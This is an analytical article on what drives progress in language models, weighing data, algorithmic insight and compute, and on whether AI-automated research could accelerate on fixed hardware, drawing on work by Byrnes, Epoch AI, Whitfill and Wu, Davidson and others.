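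They estimated from larger samples that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens could beat a standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4, and reaching it would take almost five years if compute grows fivefold a year. This is another long extrapolation, since the largest sample had 10 billion tokens. Most labs still gain from filtering. But if the result holds, filtering is an insight that loses value as compute grows, unlike the transformer, which gains value.

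### Is curated data insight, data or compute?

When a lab filters web pages written by people, the improvement comes from knowing which pages to keep. One commenter on Byrnes's essay counted the gain from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages selected by a program, as algorithmic because the program is an algorithm. It makes sense to call this gain insight, because another lab could apply the same filter to the same archive.

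Expert-written examples, by contrast, are data in the ordinary sense. A doctor who writes out how to reach a diagnosis adds knowledge that the web may not contain, and a lab would still have to obtain that knowledge even if it knew everything about training methods. Finding the right experts and asking them for the right examples also takes insight.

Part of the value of text from a stronger model comes from the compute used to train that model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, a method known as distillation. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and took only about 3 percent as much compute to train, which is a thirtyfold gain in efficiency if BERT's own training is left out. Training both models took about 103 percent of BERT's compute, so distillation saved no compute on the first model of this quality.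 It saves compute on every later copy, and the smaller model takes less compute to run.

Byrnes thinks distillation also explains most of the threefold yearly fall in running costs that Gundlach and colleagues found. A commenter replied that distillation should give only a one-time improvement when developers first adopt it, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answered that costs would still keep falling, because if the large model gets better each year, a lab can distill it into a smaller model than before and still reach last year's quality. The commenter largely accepted this. The saving then depends on someone continuing to train better large models, which usually takes more compute.

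A system can also generate its own training data without a stronger teacher. AlphaGo Zero's games against itself are data, and producing them took a lot of compute, but they were only useful because researchers had invented a way to learn from them. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems depends on insight, data and compute in the same way.

Even with published models, it can be hard to tell a better method from better data. A commenter told Byrnes that Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage. None of the three used distillation, so the commenter took this as evidence that Gopher had better algorithms. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's training collection had about twenty times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, and deciding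 between them would require training the same model on both collections.

### The supply of human text

Labs can't keep improving their data just by collecting and filtering more of the web. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that the internet contains 200 trillion to 500 trillion tokens of available text, but strict filtering removes most of it. DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection, keeps about 1 percent of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla guideline, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion tokens. To reach that number, a lab would have to repeat the collection more than five times, and earlier research found that repetition helps less after about four passes.

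A lab can use a looser filter, but this only delays the problem. Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model from 2025, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If a dataset of that size grew 2.5× a year, it would reach 240 trillion tokens in three years and 500 trillion in less than four.

Labs have already turned to other sources of data. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes how progress took more work after developers had used nearly all the open text on the web. To make a model do well in a particular programming language or a narrow area of finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of data for that task alone. This work can help with just one task at a time, whereas a better network design helps with almost everything.

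OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI. Part of this pays for reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives an automatic grade. An environment might be a copy of a website or a piece of software with a bug to fix. The model can try each task many times, so a lab can turn more compute into more training examples. Labs can therefore substitute hardware for data more easily than they could when models learned only from human text, but only for tasks a computer can grade reliably.

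Nobody knows how far these sources can replace human text. The experiment in which data accounted for most of the progress since 2019 used public text collections and didn't test synthetic data, expert-written examples or environments. If these sources turn out to be poor replacements, the largest source of gains in that experiment will run out. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect, and concludes that such shortages would slow rapid progress but not stop it.

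### What remains after scale and data

Byrnes divides progress in language models into five categories:

| Category | Examples | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The core learning method | Network designs, optimizers | Under 10× since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
| Longer context windows | Ways to handle long texts with less memory | Probably very important, but no figure |
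| Optimizations for particular hardware | Faster code, less precise arithmetic | Large at first, but with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation, filtering | Important, but no figure |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | Human feedback, reasoning, images, use of tools | Important, but no figure |

The figure of under 10× is a rough product of three estimates. Byrnes allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5× for five of the changes that Gundlach's team studied, and 2× for everything the team left out. These multiply to about 9×, or about 30 percent a year over eight years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates at least 16× a year, but that also includes gains from data and post-training.

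A commenter thought Byrnes's allowance for omitted techniques was too small. The commenter said the field has produced more than 40 innovations, and that one of them, an optimizer called Muon, gives a gain of about 2×. That alone would use up the whole allowance. Gundlach replied that his team knew about these techniques, but the study covered only the years up to mid-2023. The objection is reasonable, though gains from 40 techniques would overlap, so the total could still be modest.

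Byrnes's estimate is hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's guess of 4× a year. Amodei wrote in 2025 that AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers", changes that achieve the same result with less compute. Many are worth about 1.2×, some about 2× and a few about 10×. Over seven years, 4× a year would compound to about 16,000×, which Byrnes finds impossible to believe.

He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a lab's chips run at 60 percent of their top speed. The lab buys more chips, and the figure falls to 40 percent because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Its engineers then improve the software and bring the figure back to 60 percent. Amodei might call this a 1.5× gain from better algorithms. But anyone who calculates the lab's compute by assuming that the larger number of chips runs at 60 percent has already included that gain.

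Several commenters said Amodei was describing only the current rate. He had cited his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year and said progress had probably sped up. If the rate rose smoothly from 1.68× in 2020 to 4× in 2025, the total gain over those five years would be about 120×. Byrnes answered that three of Amodei's 10× changes would multiply to 1,000×, but Amodei didn't say how many there had been. His multipliers may also include better data. Amodei knows far more than Byrnes about how labs train models, as Byrnes admits, but Amodei gave no calculation that anyone could check.

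### GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes tested his view on nanochat, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy reported in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* that nanochat could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 benchmarks after about three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips. This cost about $73, roughly 600 times less. Further changes soon cut the training time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours, according to the project's documentation on Mintlify.

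Karpathy credited better hardware, software, algorithms and data without saying how much each had contributed. Byrnes offered a guess:

6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5× | 25% |
| Optimizations | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, a 30 percent yearly improvement in performance per dollar. Byrnes chose the other three to show that his view could explain the total, so the calculation doesn't test whether he is right. Still, the later experiment on small models gave figures similar to his, 12× for data and 3.7× for learning methods. Data contributed more than learning methods in both the calculation and the experiment.

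Excluding gains from cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9× a year. This is less than most estimates of software progress, even though it includes gains from data and optimizations. But nanochat only had to match a weak model from 2019, so the result is weak evidence of how efficiently labs now train much larger models, and no evidence about reasoning.

### Reasoning models as an insight

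The gain from reasoning models is the best evidence that new methods still matter a great deal. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg compared models with versions that had gone through reasoning training. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's earlier models to pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely successor with reasoning.

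On a set of difficult science questions, matching the gain from reasoning training would have taken about nine times as much training compute. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave results between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. Ho and Berg judged that reasoning training had probably added less than 20 percent to the models' training compute. DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for its R1 model, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, while leading labs often spent tens of millions on pre-training.

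But not all of the tenfold gain came from training. For the Claude models, Ho and Berg could compare scores with extended thinking on and off. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which would make each worth about 3×. The gain from thinking depends on compute spent on answers, because extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as much.

The size of the gain also depends on the task. OpenAI found little improvement in personal writing with its first reasoning model, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed almost none. Models improved most at mathematics and coding, probably because a computer can check the answers during training. Benchmarks also test these tasks disproportionately, so an average over benchmarks may exaggerate how much reasoning helps with other work.

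Reasoning models can't explain all of the recent speed-up either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress on its capability index became almost twice as fast in April 2024, but OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until September 2024. The estimated date could be a few months off, but better data or other changes in training may have started the acceleration.

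One commenter thought Byrnes should have counted reasoning as a gain in efficiency, because a small model that reasons can match a larger one that doesn't. Byrnes had put the gain from the core learning method since 2018 at no more than 10×. If reasoning multiplied that by another 10, the total would be up to 100×, or about 1.8× a year. Byrnes replied that he had left reasoning out because the estimates he was disputing didn't seem to include it, and that he hadn't meant to treat it as unimportant.

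Reasoning may also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning can only reward a model for correct answers if the model sometimes finds them, and Forethought cites evidence that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. If so, labs needed years of growth in compute before this insight could help much, though nobody has yet measured how its benefit changes with scale.

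## Can insight grow without more hardware?

In the formula Q = I × D × H, a lab can raise its insight without limit while its hardware stays the same. Some evidence counts against this. Robin Hanson suspected that researchers always have more ideas than hardware to test them on, and reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2. How far insight can grow on fixed hardware depends mainly on how much compute it takes to find new methods. This matters more now that AI systems do part of the research, because those systems also run on chips.

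### Why new methods need experiments

No theory reliably predicts whether a change to a model will help, so researchers have to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. A test at full size would cost as much as training a released model, so they usually start with small models and hope the result carries over to larger ones.

Insights from small models sometimes don't carry over to larger ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that algorithms that are good for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4. Strict data filtering is a likely example, since it helped the smallest model in Mohri's experiments but held back larger ones that trained for long enough.

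Small tests can also make a good method look bad. The curves that Gundlach's team fitted to LSTMs and transformers cross around 10^13 FLOP, so a researcher with less compute than that might have rejected the transformer. To avoid both mistakes, a lab has to test a method at several sizes and see whether the gain grows or shrinks, which takes far more compute than a single small test.

### The compute behind 36 published methods

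*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training methods. The methods came from the published descriptions of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and of the earlier models they were based on. For each method, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods need many chips for only a short time.

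| Method | Total compute (FLOP) | Speed of the chips (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to divide text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| The transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a way to standardise the numbers inside a model | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

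Nine of the 36 methods took almost no compute to develop. Many of these produce exactly the same result as an older method while using less time or memory, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. But they still needed many chips to test whether the methods worked on large clusters.

The transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. DeepMind tested its advice on model size and data by training Chinchilla, which took about 15,000 times as much compute as all the experiments in the transformer paper. Switching to the transformer and following DeepMind's advice account for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach's team could explain, so finding a valuable insight can take very little compute or a great deal.

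If we leave out methods that took almost no compute, the compute behind a new method grew about 2.5× a year. The speed of the chips used grew about 2.1× a year. Both grew faster than chips became cheaper, so researchers were spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, a typical new method will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under strict compute limits. They could have developed about half with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and a similar share with only eight H100s. He concluded that compute limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

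The growth rates support him to some extent. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, twice as fast as the experiments behind new methods, so those experiments have become smaller relative to the models that use the results. But the study counts only published experiments, and leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work that showed a method still helped in large models. It also counts every method equally, whether it saved 5 percent of compute or 90 percent. On the other hand, most of these researchers had little reason to save compute, and some could probably have made the same discovery with less.

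### What labs spend on research

Company accounts suggest that the unpublished part is large. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on training the models they released with their total spending on compute for research and development.

| Company | Period of spending | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
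|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs from each model's compute, the rental price of chips and how fully the chips were probably used. The MiniMax figure relies heavily on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent.

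The rest of the money paid for experiments, but also for generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the research share would be smaller in FLOP than in dollars.

Even so, these companies could have trained much larger models with the compute they used for research. They chose to use most of their compute to find out what works, which is good evidence that they think insight depends on hardware. A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what already works. MiniMax used a larger share of its compute for final training, which fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

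### Can researchers replace experiments?

Better researchers might need fewer experiments because they design each one better. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far this is possible by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually limits progress.

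They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in total. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 from how strongly the labs shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to wages, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

But a given amount of research compute may become less useful as models grow. In a second version of their model, Whitfill and Wu assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. They then estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

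The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a FLOP and the other uses the price of a full-size experiment. Suppose a FLOP becomes ten times cheaper while the compute needed to train the largest model grows a thousandfold. A full-size experiment then costs a hundred times as much. Over the period, labs spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, this looks like labs replacing researchers with compute. If experiments were getting more expensive relative to wages, it looks like labs paying more for experiments because hiring more researchers couldn't replace them.

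The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI suggest research compute was about nine times as large as the compute for final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant. But assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and the second version is supposed to measure the effect of that number.

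The first result also depends on the method. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. As a cheap alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### When a model supplies the idea

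So far, people have come up with the ideas and used hardware to test them. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which solves a problem computer scientists had worked on for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight, such as length, that connects every point in a network. Their method finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. The best earlier method that made no random choices was very slightly slower.

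According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, three researchers wrote that the main ideas of their proof were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The researchers checked, simplified and clarified the proof, but the insight came from a model running on hardware.

AI systems also contribute to AI research directly. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. The gain was small, but models have become much more capable since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024, Claude models could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later they could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, tasks that take 12 hours. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute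 used to run models that write code had grown 100-fold in six months.

If hardware produces insight, the product model understates the effect of hardware, because adding hardware also raises insight. Suppose, for illustration, that insight grows with the square root of hardware. Doubling the hardware then raises insight by 41 percent, and with data unchanged, quality rises 2.8-fold instead of twofold. A lab with few chips would fall behind on insight as well as on hardware.

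### Are the ideas new?

Epoch AI judged in *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had only applied known techniques. If the same is true in AI research, models might refine existing methods very quickly without inventing anything as important as the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues raise the similar possibility that AI systems will get better at improving benchmark results but remain weak at finding major breakthroughs.

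Results from the following autumn make this doubt harder to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI both published AI proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson describes a highly non-trivial step in both proofs, followed by diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". The proofs therefore seem to rely only partly on familiar techniques.

Experts need time to learn a new concept, which is one way to recognise it. By that standard, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a good candidate. The conjecture is about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems, and the proof was one of 372 results that the company released on October 6. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that almost nobody understood any of the proofs when they came out. But his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture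 for years, found much of the text unclear and full of unexplained references to earlier work. The proof may be hard to follow because its ideas are new, because it is badly written, or for both reasons.

Models could speed up AI research even if they only used known ideas. Most of the changes that Gundlach's team tested were modest refinements of such ideas. The need for experiments is a bigger obstacle. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but testing a new training method requires training models. Success in mathematics therefore shows that hardware can produce ideas, but not that AI systems doing research would need fewer experiments than people do.

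### Returns to software research

If AI systems did all the research, better software would let a lab run more of them on the same chips, and they would then improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on the returns to software research, r, defined so that each doubling of research effort eventually multiplies software efficiency by 2^r.

If r is 1, doubling the effort doubles the efficiency, which lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers, and progress continues at a steady rate. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, even though the hardware stays the same. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the supply of researchers.

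Economists usually write this as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is software efficiency, R is research effort and dA/dt is how fast efficiency improves. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and r is λ/β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 percent less time than the last. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 percent more time.

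Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the growth of OpenAI. They took software efficiency to grow about 3× a year, compute 3.7× and staff 2.3×. Compute gets a weight of two thirds and staff one third, roughly their shares of research spending. Using natural logarithms:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate of r is almost exactly on the dividing line, but it assumes that compute and research labour grow together. If compute stays fixed and the two inputs combine as a weighted product, with labour having a third of the weight, r falls to about 0.3. If the estimate of software progress were 10× a year instead of 3×, r would be 2.0, or about 0.7 with fixed compute.

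Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the number of research papers in three fields, including language models. Their central estimates were above 1, but the ranges also included values below 1. They don't trust any of these figures much, because papers are a poor measure of effort and labs use ideas from outside researchers. They argue that experiments would now teach us more than further modelling. For example, someone could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers, or test how well methods found in small training runs work in large ones. Only a few companies can afford the large runs needed for the second test.

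Cunningham and colleagues use a different test, which accounts for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own when those 4.5 points more than double research effort, which requires a gain of more than about 15 percent per point. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models improved by 16 points. Its engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9 percent per point.

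The team concluded that the loop isn't yet strong enough but is getting stronger. Different assumptions could weaken or strengthen that conclusion. If software efficiency grows 10× a year rather than the 3× the team assumed, the threshold falls to about 7 percent. But the team thinks the engineers' fourfold estimate is probably too high. If the true figure were twofold, the gain per point would be only about 4 percent.

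### Would fixed compute stop the loop?

Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is below 1, software progress on fixed compute could accelerate indefinitely only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. But then a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to set off the same acceleration, which they consider implausible.

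Tom Davidson, a researcher who expects such a loop could be powerful, examined this objection in the 2025 essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He used the CES formula to calculate how much faster software could improve if a lab had unlimited research labour but no extra compute. When the two inputs start out equally important, the greatest possible speed-up is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity:

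| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.71 | 6× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Critics used an elasticity of about 0.7 from American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about six times the current speed. Davidson thinks this ceiling is much too low for AI research. Manufacturing estimates come from small changes in the number of workers, often no more than twofold, and don't account for workers who become smarter or think faster. In a survey he mentions, eight AI researchers estimated how fast progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times as fast, with no extra compute.

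A commenter on the essay added that the ceiling depends on the starting point. For a lab whose only computer was a man with an abacus, the same formula would have predicted that modern chips could make research only a few times faster. That is a good reason not to trust the formula for such large increases or decreases in computing power.

Davidson also argues that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If a lab can train a model of a given quality with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments at that quality. But in Whitfill and Wu's second version, better software also improves the lab's largest model by the same proportion, so the number of experiments the lab can run at full size doesn't change.

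The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers need experiments at nearly full size. Davidson points out that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This argument is strong, and Barnett's growth rates support it. But part of the measured progress came from methods that work better in larger training runs, and those gains would have appeared even if researchers were finding fewer new ideas.

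Davidson's best guess was that the elasticity lies between about 0.83 and 1, which would mean that compute hardly limits the early stages but might limit the later ones. He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective compute by a factor of 100,000 in less than a year, which would leave very little time to put safeguards in place. He wrote the essay quickly and called these numbers very tentative.

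### Gains that need larger training runs

Even an unlimited supply of good ideas might not be enough. Ho has pointed out that if many important gains depend on scale, a lab also needs more training compute to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose T is 100 and A is 10, so C is 1,000. If AI researchers raise A to 100, C rises tenfold. If they then raise A to 10,000, C stays at 10,000 because the lab doesn't have enough training compute to use the better algorithms.

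One reply, from the same paper, is that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university researchers already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found. Tadepalli leaves training compute and experiment compute out of his model of AI research, so the model can show when AI labour could replace human labour, but not whether hardware would then limit progress.

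### Dividing research among a million AI systems

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't always make a lab go faster, although models of self-accelerating progress usually assume it can. No number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try out changes, see what happened and try again.

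AI research has the same problem. Each step of a training run depends on the step before it, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but can't make a single experiment arbitrarily short. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine them. Trammell expects AI systems to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. He thinks this would raise the limit a great deal but not remove it.

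The pace of progress then depends on how quickly the tools for dividing up research improve. If they improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If they improve more slowly than the technology, automation may raise the rate of progress once without causing it to keep accelerating. An estimate of r above 1 therefore isn't enough to show that progress would keep accelerating.

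Copies of the same model also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Scientific American reports a small example from 2026. Two teams submitted proofs of the same result on the same day, and both credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Both teams had heard the same open question earlier that month, which makes the coincidence less surprising, but the second proof still added much less than the first.

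Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed time to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related test on the same task by the evaluation group METR, which increased spending on an agent rather than the number of agents. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1 percent of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about the best agents, but it is the most direct measurement so far of how much insight a lab can buy with compute alone.

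## Which systems get built when one factor is scarce?

### The hardware lottery

An idea in AI research has to run well on the chips and programming tools that researchers already have, so one that does can win even if a rival idea is better. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this the "hardware lottery".

Neural networks lost the hardware lottery for decades. Researchers had backpropagation in the 1960s and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989, but computers were too slow for large networks. Hooker adds that they were poorly suited to neural networks. Ordinary processors, or CPUs, handle many different tasks but do few calculations at once. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, which is far quicker when thousands of multiplications run at once. Graphics processors, or GPUs, work this way because companies developed them to draw images for games and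 films. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Programming languages had a similar effect. LISP and Prolog, which AI researchers favoured until the mid-1990s, suited programs made of logical rules but were awkward for neural networks.

The transformer has probably benefited from the hardware lottery too. An LSTM must process tokens one at a time, while a transformer can process all the tokens in a training passage at once, which suits GPUs. Gundlach's team counted only FLOP in its comparison, so it left out this advantage. The transformer's lead would probably be larger if measured in chip time.

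Methods that win the hardware lottery also tend to keep their advantage. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million to develop and takes two to three years, so companies design chips for methods that are already popular. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. Nobody knows whether they would have beaten the usual designs on chips made for them, and the same lack of evidence about other losing ideas makes Hooker's theory hard to test.

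If she is right, the product model has an important flaw, because it treats insight as independent of a lab's chips when the same idea can be valuable on one chip and nearly useless on another.

### When hardware is scarce

The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours and cost about $5.5 million, and V3 matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta reports that its largest model of that year, Llama 3.1 405B, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips, about 11 times as many.

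Nearly all of the difference comes from one design choice. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers contain 256 small networks called experts. As *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains, a router picks eight of them for each token, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Llama uses all 405 billion. The two models learned from similar amounts of text, so the usual rule for training compute gives:

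V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama therefore needed about 11.5 times as much calculation, close to the ratio of GPU-hours, so each chip did about the same amount of useful work per hour in both runs, even though DeepSeek's chips exchanged data more slowly.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several other methods that save time or memory:

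- DualPipe schedules the work so that chips keep calculating while data moves between them.
- FP8 training stores and multiplies many numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16.
- Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict tokens beyond the next one, so it learns more from each passage.
- Latent attention compresses the record of earlier tokens that the model keeps while it writes.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that latent attention cuts the memory needed for the key-value cache by up to 93.3 percent.

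A mixture of experts saves calculation but not memory, because the model might use any expert for the next token. V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, while an H800 chip holds 80. DeepSeek uses groups of 32 chips just to process users' prompts. The design therefore suits a company serving many people from one cluster more than it suits someone with a single chip.

Developing V3 also cost much more than $5.5 million. That figure covers the final training run at rental prices, but not the earlier experiments or the researchers' salaries.

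It is harder to show that scarcity caused DeepSeek to work this way. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho argues that a lab with little compute has more reason to try risky methods that could save a lot of it, because a lab planning a much larger run loses more if a risky method fails. This fits Meta's explanation in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it chose a standard transformer over a mixture of experts "to maximize training stability".

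But labs with plenty of hardware also use mixtures of experts. Google researchers published an influential version in 2017, and OpenAI used the design for gpt-oss-20b. Scarcity may have pushed DeepSeek to adopt and refine the design, but it didn't produce it.

### When hardware is plentiful

Meta made a similar choice in post-training, using fairly simple methods because more complex reinforcement learning tended to be less stable and harder to scale. This is sensible when hardware is plentiful. If a lab has ten times the compute, a dependable method that wastes some of it may be better than an efficient one that might fail halfway through a run.

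For years, OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that, on that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. But it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

GPT-4.5 was disappointing in at least one important area, coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it a worse coder than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

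Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the most detailed explanation of the drop in training compute. Until reasoning models appeared in 2024, labs typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. The roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training changed the best way to divide money between the two.

In an illustrative example, a lab spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could do equally well with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the total cost from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could then put more post-training into the smaller model and overtake GPT-4.5.

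OpenAI might have done even better by training GPT-4.5 the same way. But a larger model needs more compute for each practice attempt, and the company would have needed more experiments and training tasks. It was also under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models had been better at coding than its own. Even a lab with a lot of hardware can be short of time and suitable data.

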